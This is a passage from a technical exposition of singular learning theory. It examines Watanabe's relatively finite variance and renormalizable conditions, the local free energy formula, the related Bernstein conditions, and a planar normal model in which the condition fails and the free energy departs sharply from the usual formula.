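The second requirement implies the first. If $w_1$ is another minimiser, then $\mathbb{E}[f(X,w_1)] = 0$, so the bound gives $\mathbb{E}[f(X,w_1)^2] = 0$, and $w_1$ and $w^*$ assign the same density to almost every observation that $q$ can produce. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) assumes throughout that every $p(x|w)$ has the same support as $q$, so the two distributions are identical. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) uses the contrapositive to show that the bound fails whenever two minimisers give different distributions. Keeping the requirements separate is still useful because the proof uses them at different points.

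Essential uniqueness does not imply the bound. Watanabe's planar model has only one minimiser, so it trivially satisfies essential uniqueness, but it violates the bound.

Sources differ on which parameters must satisfy the bound. In the 2012 paper on the Bayesian information criterion, Watanabe requires it only where the excess loss is at most some $\varepsilon$. His 2018 textbook, *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics*, requires it for every parameter and every choice of reference minimiser, and *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) also states it for every parameter. On a compact set these versions agree. Where $K^* > \varepsilon$, the second moment is at most some constant $M$, so $\mathbb{E}[f] \ge (\varepsilon/M)\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ holds automatically. Under essential uniqueness every minimiser gives the same $f$, so the choice of reference does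 not matter.

The condition is named after the variance, but it bounds the second moment. The two differ by $K^*(w)^2$, which is at most a constant times $K^*(w)$ on a compact set, so one is bounded by a multiple of $K^*(w)$ exactly when the other is.

### The renormalizable condition

Watanabe's first results on the free energy, from 2001 and 2009, dealt with realizable truths. To include unrealizable ones, Watanabe introduced what he called the renormalizable condition in 2010. Write $p_0$ for the distribution that all minimisers share and $p_w$ for $p(\cdot|w)$. The condition is that there are constants $A, \varepsilon > 0$ with

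$$L(w) - L(w^*) \;\ge\; A\,D(p_0\|p_w) \qquad\text{whenever } D(p_0\|p_w) \le \varepsilon.$$

The right-hand side measures how far the model's distribution has moved from $p_0$, and the left-hand side measures how much worse its predictions have become. A model violates the condition if its distribution can change substantially while its loss increases very little. The term "renormalizable" comes from physics, where it describes a system for which some rescaling leads to a universal law.

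The variance bound follows from this in two steps. Since $p_w = p_0e^{-f}$ and both densities integrate to 1,

$$D(p_0\|p_w) = \int p_0(x)\,\big(f + e^{-f} - 1\big)\,dx.$$

The function $t + e^{-t} - 1$ is never negative and is close to $t^2/2$ for small $t$. Its ratio to $t^2$ decreases in $t$, from $e-2 \approx 0.72$ at $t=-1$ to $1/e \approx 0.37$ at $t=1$. So if $|f| \le 1$, the renormalizable condition gives

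$$L(w) - L(w^*) \;\ge\; \frac{A}{e}\int p_0(x)\,f(x,w)^2\,dx.$$

Unlike the bound in the definition, this one averages $f^2$ under $p_0$ instead of $q$ and needs $f$ to be bounded. If $f$ is bounded and the ratio $q/p_0$ lies between two positive constants, these differences affect only the constant, and the same inequalities give the converse, so the two conditions are equivalent. With normal noise, $f$ is unbounded in $x$, and $q$ may have heavier tails than $p_0$. The 2012 paper avoids the problem by assuming the bound under $q$ directly. *Large Deviation Strategy for Inverse Problem* (2011) uses the 2010 inequality, which it calls the "coherence condition", with an explicit constant that gets smaller as the range of $f$ grows.

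### Signal and noise

To see what the bound does, consider the sum that appears in the exponent of the free energy integral:

$$nK_n(w) = \sum_{i=1}^n f(X_i,w) = n\big(L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\big).$$

The sum $\sum_{i=1}^n f(X_i, w)$ has mean $nK^*(w)$ and standard deviation at most $\sqrt{n\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]}$. As in the rough argument for the global theorem, the integral depends mostly on parameters where $nK^*(w)$ is of order one. At these parameters, the variance bound limits the standard deviation to $\sqrt{nK^*(w)/c}$, which is also of order one. The noise can therefore multiply the integrand only by a random factor that does not grow with $n$.

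Without the bound, the noise can be much larger. Suppose $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ equaled $\sqrt{K^*}$. At a parameter with $K^* = 10^{-6}$, the sum of $f$ over a million samples has mean 1. Each term has second moment $10^{-3}$, so the standard deviation of the sum is about 32. The sum could easily be $-30$, which would make the integrand $e^{30}$ instead of the noiseless approximation $e^{-1}$.

### Dividing the noise by the square root of the loss

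This comparison holds at each parameter separately, but the integral is over the whole ball. A proof must therefore control the noise at all parameters in the ball simultaneously, including those arbitrarily close to the minimisers.

*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* points out that the fluctuation divided by $\sqrt{K^*}$ is not well defined where $K^*=0$, which complicates the obvious approach of showing that this quotient behaves well. For example, suppose the model is a normal distribution in the plane with mean $w$ and unit covariance, and the true distribution is standard normal. Then $f = \|w\|^2/2 - w\cdot x$ and $K^* = \|w\|^2/2$. As $w$ approaches the origin along a unit vector $e$, the quotient $f/\sqrt{K^*}$ tends to $-\sqrt2\,e\cdot x$, which depends on the direction of approach.

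Resolution of singularities fixes this. In the coordinates $w_1 = u_1$, $w_2 = u_1u_2$, the log density ratio becomes

$$f = u_1\Big(\tfrac12u_1(1+u_2^2) - x_1 - u_2x_2\Big),$$

and after division by $u_1$ the limit at $u_1 = 0$ is $-x_1 - u_2x_2$. The second coordinate now records the direction, so the limit is a well-defined function of $u$.

The same works in general if the variance bound holds. Choose coordinates $w = g(u)$ in which $K^*(g(u)) = u^{2k}$, short for $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$. The bound becomes

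$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X,g(u))^2\big] \le \frac{u^{2k}}{c}.$$

Suppose $k_1 > 0$, and expand $f$ as a power series in $u_1$ whose coefficients depend on $x$ and the other coordinates. If the series began with a power $u_1^j$ with $j < k_1$, the left-hand side would shrink like $u_1^{2j}$ for typical values of the other coordinates. The right-hand side shrinks faster, like $u_1^{2k_1}$, which is a contradiction for small $u_1$. So $u_1^{k_1}$ divides $f$. Repeating the argument for each coordinate gives Watanabe's standard form,

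$$f(x,g(u)) = u^k\,a(x,u),$$

where $a$ is analytic in $u$. Taking means on both sides shows that $\mathbb{E}[a(X,u)] = u^k$, and the bound gives $\mathbb{E}[a(X,u)^2] \le 1/c$.

Conversely, if $f$ has the standard form, then $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = u^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]$, and the variance bound follows because $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$ has a finite maximum on a compact set. So $f$ is divisible by $u^k$ exactly when the variance bound holds. Hironaka's theorem alone does not guarantee that $f$ is divisible by $u^k$, because it puts only the mean of $f$ into monomial form.

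The one-unit tanh network $a\tanh(bx)$, with labels $y$ that are pure noise, is an example with a real singularity. Writing $\tanh(bx) = b\,h(x,b)$, we get

$$f = ab\,\big(\tfrac12 ab\,h^2 - y\,h\big), \qquad K^* = \tfrac12a^2b^2\,\mathbb{E}[h^2].$$

The factor $ab$ is zero on both lines of minimisers, $a=0$ and $b=0$, so $f$ is zero there for every sample, not just on average. Dividing $f$ by $ab\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h^2]/2}$, which is the square root of $K^*$ up to sign, produces a function whose second moment is 2 on both lines. Watanabe gives the same value, $\mathbb{E}[a(X,u)^2]=2$ at the minimisers, for every realizable truth.

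### From the standard form to the local free energy

Define the normalized fluctuation

$$\xi_n(u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(u^k - a(X_i,u)\big).$$

Each term has mean zero, and substituting the standard form into the sum gives

$$nK_n(g(u)) = n\,u^{2k} - \sqrt n\,u^k\,\xi_n(u).$$

Watanabe proves that $\xi_n$ converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. He assumes that the parameter set is compact and that $f$ is analytic in $w$ as a function with a finite sixth moment. It follows that the largest value of $|\xi_n(u)|$ over the whole region, which we call $\Xi_n$, stays bounded in probability.

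A short argument now gives the free energy up to a bounded term. For any two real numbers, $|st| \le s^2/2 + t^2/2$. Applied to $\sqrt n\,u^k$ and $\xi_n(u)$, this gives

$$\tfrac12nK^* - \tfrac12\Xi_n^2 \;\le\; nK_n \;\le\; \tfrac32nK^* + \tfrac12\Xi_n^2 .$$

The random integral therefore lies between two integrals without noise, multiplied by random factors:

$$e^{-\Xi_n^2/2}\int e^{-\frac32nK^*}\varphi\,dw \;\le\; \int e^{-nK_n}\varphi\,dw \;\le\; e^{\Xi_n^2/2}\int e^{-\frac12nK^*}\varphi\,dw.$$

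By the volume law, each of the outer integrals is of order $n^{-\lambda(w^*)}(\log n)^{m(w^*)-1}$. The constants $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ do not change the order, because they amount to replacing $n$ by a fixed multiple of $n$. Since $nL_n(w) = nL_n(w^*) + nK_n(w)$, taking negative logarithms gives the local free energy formula on a ball $B$ around $w^*$:

$$F_n(B) - nL_n(w^*) \;=\; \log\frac{n^{\lambda(w^*)}}{(\log n)^{m(w^*)-1}} \;+\; O_P(1).$$

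The right-hand side grows like $\lambda(w^*)\log n$, with a smaller $\log\log n$ correction when the multiplicity exceeds 1.

The standard form holds only near the minimisers, where $K^* \le \varepsilon$. Elsewhere in the ball, $nK_n$ is at least $n\varepsilon$ minus a random term of order $\sqrt n$, so that region contributes at most about $e^{-n\varepsilon}$, which is negligible. This step needs no variance bound. The local triplet uses the prior renormalized on the ball, which shifts the free energy by a constant. The formula still assumes that the ball is small enough to contain no minimiser more degenerate than $w^*$.

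Watanabe's own proof is more precise about the bounded term. In a single coordinate with $K^* = u^{2k}$ and prior weight $u^h$, the substitution $v = n^{1/(2k)}u$ gives

$$\int e^{-nu^{2k} + \sqrt n\,u^k\xi_n}\,u^h\,du \;=\; n^{-\frac{h+1}{2k}}\int e^{-v^{2k} + v^k\xi_n}\,v^h\,dv .$$

All the explicit dependence on $n$ is now in the prefactor, whose exponent is $\lambda$. The remaining integral depends on the noise but tends to a limiting distribution. With several coordinates, ties in the minimum of $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$ produce the powers of $\log n$. The word "renormalizable" refers to this rescaling. It works because the noise enters as $\sqrt n\,u^k$, which is the square root of the signal term $nu^{2k}$. If $f$ were divisible only by a lower power of $u$, no single substitution would remove $n$ from both terms.

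Of the two requirements, the variance bound makes $f$ divisible by $u^k$, which keeps $\Xi_n$ bounded, and essential uniqueness gives the leading term $nL_n(w^*)$ a definite value. If two minimisers gave different distributions, their values of $nL_n$ would typically differ by an amount of order $\sqrt n$. For a million samples, $\sqrt n$ is 1,000, while $\log n$ is about 13.8.

### Realizable truths and regular minima

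In the 2012 paper, Watanabe remarks that the bound holds if the truth is realizable by the model or regular for it, and may fail if it is neither. The proofs for the two cases where it holds are short, and they also show why the bound can fail in other cases.

Start with a realizable truth, so that $q = p(\cdot|w^*)$. The formula for $D(p_0\|p_w)$ now has $q$ in place of $p_0$:

$$K^*(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[f + e^{-f} - 1\big].$$

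If $f$ is at most some constant $M$, the integrand is at least a positive multiple of $f^2$, and the bound follows. No lower bound on $f$ is needed, because $e^{-f}$ is very large when $f$ is large and negative.

If $f$ is unbounded, the bound can be proved by contradiction. Suppose it fails near $w^*$. Since $K^*$ and $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ are analytic functions of $w$, the curve selection lemma gives an analytic curve $w(s)$ leading into $w^*$ along which $K^*/\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ tends to 0. Along this curve, $f = s^j\big(a_j(x) + O(s)\big)$ in mean square, for some $j \ge 1$ and some nonzero function $a_j$, so $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ is close to $s^{2j}\,\mathbb{E}[a_j^2]$. For fixed $x$, $(f + e^{-f} - 1)/s^{2j}$ tends to $a_j(x)^2/2$, at least along a suitable sequence of values of $s$. This expression is never negative, so by Fatou's lemma $K^*/s^{2j}$ is at least $\mathbb{E}[a_j^2]/2$ in the limit.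 Hence $K^*/\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ is at least $1/2$ in the limit, which contradicts its tending to 0 along the curve.

For normal noise one can compute the constant. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* checks the hypotheses of Watanabe's theorem for a realizable model in which $y$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate and its mean is a polynomial in the parameters. If $\delta(w)$ is the difference between the model's mean and the true mean, then

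$$\mathbb{E}[f] = \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f^2] = \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\|\delta\|^4}{4\sigma^4} = \Big(2 + \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}[f].$$

On a compact set $\|\delta\|$ has a maximum, so the bracket does too. Close to the minimisers the bracket is nearly 2, so $c$ can be close to $1/2$ there, whatever the singularities look like. (Watanabe's 2010 paper has $1/2$ where this calculation has 2, in its remark that the variance of $f$ is proportional to the divergence, but the normal example in the same paper gives 2.)

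Suppose instead that the Hessian $J$ of $L$ at $w^*$ is positive definite. Near $w^*$, the excess loss is then at least a positive constant times $\|w-w^*\|^2$. Since $f$ is zero at $w^*$ and differentiable in mean square, $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ is at most a constant times $\|w-w^*\|^2$, and therefore at most a constant times the excess loss. This proof does not use realizability and applies to any local minimum with a positive definite Hessian, whether or not it is global.

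The constant does depend on how badly the model is misspecified. Let $I = \mathbb{E}[\nabla\log p\,\nabla\log p^\top]$ be the second-moment matrix of the gradients at $w^*$. As $w$ approaches $w^*$ along a direction $v$,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f]} \;\to\; \frac{2\,v^\top I\,v}{v^\top J\,v}.$$

If the truth is realizable, then $I = J$ and the limit is 2. If the model is normal with mean $w$ and variance 1 but the truth has mean 0 and variance 4, then $I = 4$ and $J = 1$, so the limit is 8, and the noise is larger but still proportional to the loss.

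Comparing second-order terms shows that the variance bound implies $I \preceq J/(2c)$ at $w^*$. If $J$ is not invertible, it follows that $v^\top Iv = 0$ in every direction $v$ where $v^\top Jv = 0$. Muta and Imaizumi assume the same covariance inequality in their covering theorem, with $\alpha = 1/(2c)$. The variance bound is stronger because it also constrains the higher-order terms that determine how the loss rises in flat directions.

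### The condition on a ball

At a local minimum, the free energy argument uses only parameters in the ball $B$, so the condition has to hold on $B$, with $w^*$ as the reference. If it holds on one ball, it holds on every smaller ball around $w^*$, with the same constant. The only question about the radius is therefore whether the condition holds for some choice of it.

If $w^*$ is not a global minimiser, it makes no difference whether the full model satisfies the condition. The global condition compares each parameter with a global minimiser $w_0$. Near $w^*$ the excess loss over $w_0$ is bounded away from zero, so the global bound holds automatically there and does not constrain how $f$ behaves relative to $w^*$.

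Nor does it help if the truth is realizable elsewhere in parameter space, because it is still unrealizable in the local triplet. The proof for realizable truths used the identity $\mathbb{E}[e^{-f}] = 1$, which holds because $q$ cancels $p(x|w^*)$ in

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{-f}] = \int q(x)\,\frac{p(x|w)}{p(x|w^*)}\,dx .$$

At a non-global minimum nothing cancels, and the integral can be larger than 1. For example, a polynomial curve of means can agree with Watanabe's planar model to fourth order at $a=0$ and pass through the true mean at $a=1$. The truth is then realizable, but the bound still fails at the local minimum.

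Of the sufficient conditions in Watanabe's remark, only regularity can therefore apply at a non-global minimum. Regularity requires a positive definite Hessian, which is rare in neural networks because their redundant parameters usually create flat directions. At a degenerate non-global minimum, one has to check the relatively finite variance bound directly.

It can hold there. In the one-parameter model used above to define the coefficient, the data are standard normal and the model's mean is $1 + h(w)$ with $h(w) = w^4(1-2w)$. At the non-global minimum $w^*=0$,

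$$f = h + \tfrac12h^2 - hx, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f] = h + \tfrac12h^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f^2] = \big(h+\tfrac12h^2\big)^2 + h^2.$$

For small $h$ the second moment is about $2h^2$, much smaller than the mean. On the interval $|w| \le 0.4$, $h$ is at most 0.046 and the bound holds with $c = 10$. The noise is weaker here than near a realizable minimum, where $c$ is about $1/2$. In the standard form, $K^*$ is approximately $w^4$, so $f$ only needs to be divisible by $w^2$, and $f$ is divisible by $w^4$. The local free energy is therefore $nL_n(0) + \tfrac14\log n + O_P(1)$.

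Lau and colleagues remark that the condition holds automatically for realizable truths, including experiments in which a target network generates the labels, such as theirs with deep linear networks. That covers the global triplet. If training on synthetic labels stops at a local minimum that is not global, the remark does not apply, because the labels come from a network in the model but not from one in the ball. For experiments on real data, they say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is. They and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* both add that the theory's technical assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, so a violation does not by itself prove the formula wrong.

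### The Bernstein condition in learning theory

Learning theorists use the same inequality for a different purpose. They want to know when the excess loss of a trained predictor falls like $1/n$ instead of the slower $1/\sqrt n$. Let $f$ now be the loss of any predictor in a class minus the loss of the best one. The $\beta$-Bernstein condition, for $\beta$ between 0 and 1, is

$$\mathbb{E}[f^2] \le B\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^\beta$$

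for some constant $B$ and every predictor in the class. *Exponential Stochastic Inequality* (2023) traces its use in risk bounds to Bartlett and Mendelson (2006), among others, and calls the case $\beta=1$ the strong Bernstein condition. With log loss and the parameters in a ball as the class, the strong condition is the variance bound, with $B = 1/c$.

A related condition limits exponential moments. The strong central condition requires $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\eta f}] \le 1$ for some $\eta>0$ and every predictor in the class. A realizable truth satisfies it with $\eta=1$, by the identity used above. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) shows that the central and Bernstein conditions are essentially equivalent for bounded losses. One direction follows from the inequality $e^{-t} \le 1 - t + (e-2)t^2$, valid for $t \ge -1$. If $f \ge -b$ and the variance bound holds, then for $\eta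 = \min\big(1/b,\; c/(2(e-2))\big)$,

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{-\eta f}] \;\le\; 1 - \eta\,\mathbb{E}[f] + (e-2)\,\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[f^2] \;\le\; 1 - \tfrac12\eta\,\mathbb{E}[f].$$

*Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023) derives its version of the central condition with these constants.

The equivalence fails for unbounded losses. The standard counterexample, in *Fast rates in statistical and online learning*, is the family of all normal distributions with variance 1. If the truth has mean 0 and the predictor has mean $\mu$, then $\mathbb{E}[f] = \mu^2/2$ and $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mu^2 + \mu^4/4$. Their ratio, $2 + \mu^2/2$, grows without limit, so no constant bounds it for all $\mu$, although the central condition holds with $\eta=1$. The second moment is large because distant predictors are so bad, which does not make them hard to reject. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded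 Loss Functions* (2016) notes that the condition holds in this example if the variance replaces the second moment. The variance is $\mu^2$, which is twice the mean.

None of this affects a small ball around a minimum. If the log density ratio is analytic in $w$ in mean square, as Watanabe assumes, the central condition on the ball implies the variance bound near $w^*$ even when $f$ is unbounded in $x$. The proof is the curve argument for realizable truths, which uses $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\eta f}] = 1$ at $\eta=1$ but also works with $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\eta f}] \le 1$. The local free energy formula therefore holds on a ball around a non-global minimum if, for some fixed $\eta>0$, the average of $\big(p(x|w)/p(x|w^*)\big)^\eta$ under $q$ is at most 1 throughout the ball. In the one-parameter example, the average with $\eta=1$ is $e^{-h}$, which is at most 1 because $h \ge 0$.

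Fast-rate theory also has weaker conditions for cases where the strong one fails. *A Statistical Learning Assessment of Huber Regression* (2020) uses one that adds a term to the right-hand side that does not vanish with the excess loss. For the free energy, such a term would have to shrink at least as fast as $1/n$, because at parameters where $K^*$ is about $1/n$, an extra $\tau$ in $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ adds $n\tau$ to the variance of $nK_n$, which has to stay bounded.

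Intermediate values of $\beta$ cover the case where essential uniqueness holds but relatively finite variance fails. Under essential uniqueness, $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ is zero wherever $K^*$ is zero. Both functions are analytic, so the Łojasiewicz inequality gives $\mathbb{E}[f^2] \le B\,(K^*)^\beta$ on the ball for some $\beta>0$. Essential uniqueness therefore guarantees a Bernstein condition with some positive exponent, while relatively finite variance requires the exponent to be 1. If essential uniqueness fails, some minimiser has $K^*=0$ and $\mathbb{E}[f^2]>0$, so only $\beta=0$ is possible.

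The exponent determines the excess loss at which signal and noise balance. The mean of $nK_n$ is $nK^*$ and its standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{nB(K^*)^\beta}$. These are equal when

$$K^* = (B/n)^{1/(2-\beta)},$$

which is of order $1/n$ for $\beta=1$ and $1/\sqrt n$ for $\beta=0$. In Watanabe's planar model, $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ is of order $\sqrt{K^*}$ near the minimum, so $\beta=1/2$ and the balance is at $n^{-2/3}$. Watanabe found the same power of $n$ in the model's expected prediction error.

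## A minimum where noise outweighs the loss

Watanabe's planar model satisfies essential uniqueness but not the variance bound. It is also simple enough for the free energy to be worked out by hand, and the answer is nowhere near $\lambda\log n$. The data are standard normal in the plane, and the model is normal with unit covariance and mean

$$\mu(a) = \big(a,\ \sqrt{a^4-a^2+1}\big).$$

The squared length of the mean is $1 + a^4$, so the loss at $a$ exceeds the loss at $w^*=0$ by $a^4/2$. This excess is at most $\varepsilon$ on an interval of length $2(2\varepsilon)^{1/4}$, which gives $\lambda(0) = 1/4$ and multiplicity 1. If the free energy formula held, $F_n - nL_n(0)$ would be $\tfrac14\log n$ plus a bounded term. For a million samples, $\tfrac14\log n$ is about 3.5.

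Let $h(a) = \sqrt{a^4-a^2+1} - 1$, which is $-\tfrac12a^2 + \tfrac38a^4$ up to higher powers. For an observation $(x,y)$,

$$f = \tfrac12a^4 - ax - h(a)\,y, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f^2] = a^2 + h(a)^2 + \tfrac14a^8 .$$

Near $a=0$ the second moment is about $a^2$, while the mean is about $a^4/2$. Their ratio $\mathbb{E}[f]/\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ is about $a^2/2$ and tends to zero, so no constant $c$ satisfies the condition. The term $ax$ alone causes the failure, since the noise in the $y$ direction has second moment $h(a)^2 \approx a^4/4$, only half the excess loss. The standard form requires $f$ to be divisible by $a^2$, and $ax$ is not.

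Current work still excludes cases like this by assumption. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) uses the local coefficient to predict which of several equally good explanations a Bayesian agent will come to believe, and it assumes Watanabe's renormalizable condition. The planar model violates this condition because the distribution moves by a divergence of about $a^2/2$ while the loss rises by only $a^4/2$.

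### The free energy

Let $\xi$ and $\eta$ be the sums of the $x$ and $y$ coordinates of the sample, each divided by $\sqrt n$. They are independent standard normal variables for every $n$. The exponent in the free energy integral is minus

$$nK_n(a) = \tfrac12na^4 - \sqrt n\,a\,\xi - \sqrt n\,h(a)\,\eta .$$

The last term turns out to be smaller than the other two. Without it, setting the derivative to zero gives $2na^3 = \sqrt n\,\xi$, so the empirical minimiser is approximately

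$$\hat a = \Big(\frac{\xi}{2\sqrt n}\Big)^{1/3},$$

at a distance of order $n^{-1/6}$ from the population minimum. There the noise term $\sqrt n\,\hat a\,\xi$ equals $2n\hat a^4$, four times the loss term, and the total is

$$-\tfrac32\,n\hat a^4 = -\tfrac32\,2^{-4/3}\,|\xi|^{4/3}\,n^{1/3} \approx -0.595\,|\xi|^{4/3}\,n^{1/3}.$$

The neglected term contributes about $\tfrac12\sqrt n\,\hat a^2\eta$, which is of order $n^{1/6}$. What remains is the width of the peak. The second derivative of $nK_n$ at $\hat a$ is about $6n\hat a^2$, of order $n^{2/3}$, and a Gaussian approximation to the integral adds half its logarithm. Provided the prior is positive and continuous at 0,

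$$F_n - nL_n(0) = -0.595\,|\xi|^{4/3}n^{1/3} + 0.315\,|\xi|^{2/3}\eta\,n^{1/6} + \tfrac13\log n + O_P(1).$$

The average of $|\xi|^{4/3}$ is about 0.831, so the leading term has mean $-0.495\,n^{1/3}$, which is about $-49$ at a million samples. The logarithmic term adds only 4.6, and the middle term has mean zero and standard deviation 2.9. The formula gives 3.5, which has the wrong sign and the wrong size, and the discrepancy grows with $n$.

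In a sample of size $n = 10^6$ with $\xi = 1$ and $\eta = 0$, the empirical minimiser is at $a = 0.079$, where the population excess loss times $n$ is 20. The posterior is a bump of width 0.005 around that point. The volume law measures the set of parameters with excess loss up to about $1/n$, which is the interval $|a| \le 0.038$. It describes this neighbourhood of $w^*$ correctly, but almost none of the posterior mass is there.

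If we measure from the empirical minimiser instead, the power of $n$ disappears and

$$F_n - nL_n(\hat a) = \tfrac13\log n + O_P(1).$$

The coefficient is $1/3$, still not $1/4$, because the bump has width of order $n^{-1/3}$. Under relatively finite variance, changing the reference from $w^*$ to the empirical minimiser would shift the free energy by a bounded amount and would not change the coefficient of $\log n$. An estimator that uses the empirical minimiser as its reference therefore estimates something other than $\lambda(w^*)$ here.

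The formula still holds in rare samples. If $|\xi|$ is below about $n^{-1/4}$, the noise in the $x$ direction is no larger than the loss at the parameters that contribute most to the free energy, and the free energy is $\tfrac14\log n$ plus a bounded term. The probability of such a sample is about 2.5% when $n$ is one million, and it goes to zero as $n$ grows.

Watanabe did not compute the free energy of this model itself. The 2010 paper derives the $n^{-2/3}$ prediction error instead. The exponent is right, but the printed constant $Q$ omits a factor of $2^{-4/3}$ and should be 0.330 instead of 0.831. With this correction, a parameter drawn from the posterior has an average population loss of $L(0) + 0.165\,n^{-2/3}$, while the Bayesian predictive distribution, which averages the model's densities over the posterior, has expected loss

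$$L(0) - 0.165\,n^{-2/3}.$$

The Bayesian predictive distribution predicts better than the best parameter in the model, so estimating the coefficient from the usual $\lambda/n$ excess error would give a negative number here. The functional variance, $n$ times the average posterior variance of the log likelihood of one observation, grows like $0.66\,n^{1/3}$, whereas in the usual theory it approaches a constant. Here, as in the usual theory, the training loss plus the posterior variance term (WAIC) estimates the prediction error to leading order.

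### The truth at the centre of curvature

For a normal model with unit covariance, the population loss is half the squared distance from the model's mean to the true mean, plus a constant. Minimising it means finding the point on the curve $\mu(a)$ nearest to the true mean. The empirical loss $L_n$ has the same form, with the sample mean in place of the true mean. The sample mean differs from the true mean by $(\xi,\eta)/\sqrt n$, and this difference is the only source of randomness in $L_n$ apart from a term that is constant in $a$.

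At $a=0$ the curve passes through $(0,1)$. The unit circle around the origin passes through the same point, with height

$$\sqrt{1-a^2} = 1 - \tfrac12a^2 - \tfrac18a^4 - \dots,$$

and the curve's height is $1 - \tfrac12a^2 + \tfrac38a^4 - \dots$. The two agree up to third order. The origin is therefore the curve's centre of curvature at $(0,1)$, the centre of the circle that fits it best there. As $a$ changes, the mean slides along something very close to a circle around the truth. Its distance from the truth hardly changes, so the loss is flat, but the mean itself moves at speed 1, so the model's predictions change at first order.

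This explains why the minimiser moves so far. If the truth moves sideways by $1/\sqrt n$, its distance to the points on a circular arc changes slightly, at a steady rate along the arc. Only the quartic departure from the circle counteracts this linear change, so the nearest point moves a distance of order $n^{-1/6}$ before the two balance. The geometry also explains why the predictive distribution is closer to the truth than any distribution in the model. It averages several points on the arc, so it lies inside the arc, closer to the centre, where the truth is.

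The same picture holds in higher dimensions. Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, study a student network trained to match a fixed teacher under squared error. They treat the functions that the student can represent as a surface and the teacher as a point. Suppose the teacher lies at distance $\gamma$ from a point of the surface, along a unit vector perpendicular to it. In suitable coordinates the Hessian of half the squared distance is then

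$$I_d - \gamma\,S,$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the surface and the eigenvalues of $S$ are its principal curvatures in that perpendicular direction. The Hessian is degenerate exactly when $\gamma = 1/\kappa$ for one of the principal curvatures $\kappa$. Such teachers are known as focal points. In the planar model $\kappa=1$ and $\gamma=1$.

Where the function space is smooth and the network's parameters can move the function in every direction along it, this determines whether the variance bound holds under normal noise of fixed variance. We can choose local coordinates in which $v$ gives the position on the surface and the other coordinates leave the function unchanged. Then $f$ depends only on $v$, and $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ is of order $\|v\|^2$, because any movement along the surface changes the predictions. The bound therefore holds at a local minimum exactly when $K^*$ is at least a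 positive multiple of $\|v\|^2$, or equivalently, when the truth is not a focal point there. Flat directions that come from redundant parameters do not affect whether the bound holds.

### Moving the truth

Now put the true mean at $(0,t)$ and keep the model as it is. The excess loss at $a$ over $a=0$ becomes

$$K^*(a) = \tfrac12a^4 - t\,h(a) \approx \tfrac12\Big(t\,a^2 + \big(1-\tfrac34t\big)a^4\Big).$$

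At $t=1$ the truth is on the curve, so it is realizable. As $t$ decreases, the truth moves towards the centre of curvature. For $t>0$ the second derivative at 0 is $t$, so 0 is a regular minimum with $\lambda(0) = 1/2$, and the variance bound holds near it. The second moment of $f$ is still about $a^2$, so the ratio $\mathbb{E}[f^2]/\mathbb{E}[f]$ tends to $2/t$ as $a \to 0$. At $t=0$ the bound fails and the coefficient drops to $1/4$. For $t<0$ the point $a=0$ is a local maximum, and two new minima appear near $a = \pm\sqrt{|t|/2}$. Both are regular, with second derivative about $2|t|$, but they have exactly the same loss and give different distributions.

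So the condition holds for every positive $t$, however small. It would be a mistake to take much comfort from that at a fixed sample size. Ignoring the quartic term, the empirical minimiser solves $nta = \sqrt n\,\xi$, so $\hat a = \xi/(t\sqrt n)$. The quartic term is negligible there only if $\hat a^2$ is much smaller than $t$, which requires

$$n \gg t^{-3}.$$

For smaller samples the model behaves as it does at $t=0$, and the free energy falls like $n^{1/3}$. Once $n$ is well beyond $t^{-3}$, completing the square gives

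$$F_n - nL_n(0) \approx -\frac{\xi^2}{2t} + \tfrac12\log(nt).$$

The first term no longer depends on $n$, so it belongs to the bounded remainder in the free energy formula, although it is very large when $t$ is small.

| Height $t$ of the truth | $\mathbb{E}[f^2]/\mathbb{E}[f]$ near $a=0$ | $\lambda(0)$ | $t^{-3}$ | Mean of $-\xi^2/(2t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (realizable) | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | −0.5 |
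| 0.1 | 20 | 1/2 | 1,000 | −5 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 1/2 | 1,000,000 | −50 |
| 0 | unbounded | 1/4 | none | none |

At $t = 0.01$, the formula begins to describe the free energy somewhere above a million samples. Even then, $\tfrac12\log n$ is about 7, while the remainder averages $-50$. The $\tfrac12\log n$ term does not reach 50 until $n$ is about $10^{43}$, so although the theorem holds at $t = 0.01$, it gives almost no information about any dataset that could exist.

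### A version that is not a global minimum

For an explicit case of the same failure at a non-global minimum of a realizable model, describe the mean by its distance $r$ from the origin and the angle $a$ through which it has turned:

$$\mu(a) = r(a)\,(\sin a,\ \cos a), \qquad r(a) = 1 + \tfrac12a^4 - \tfrac32a^5 .$$

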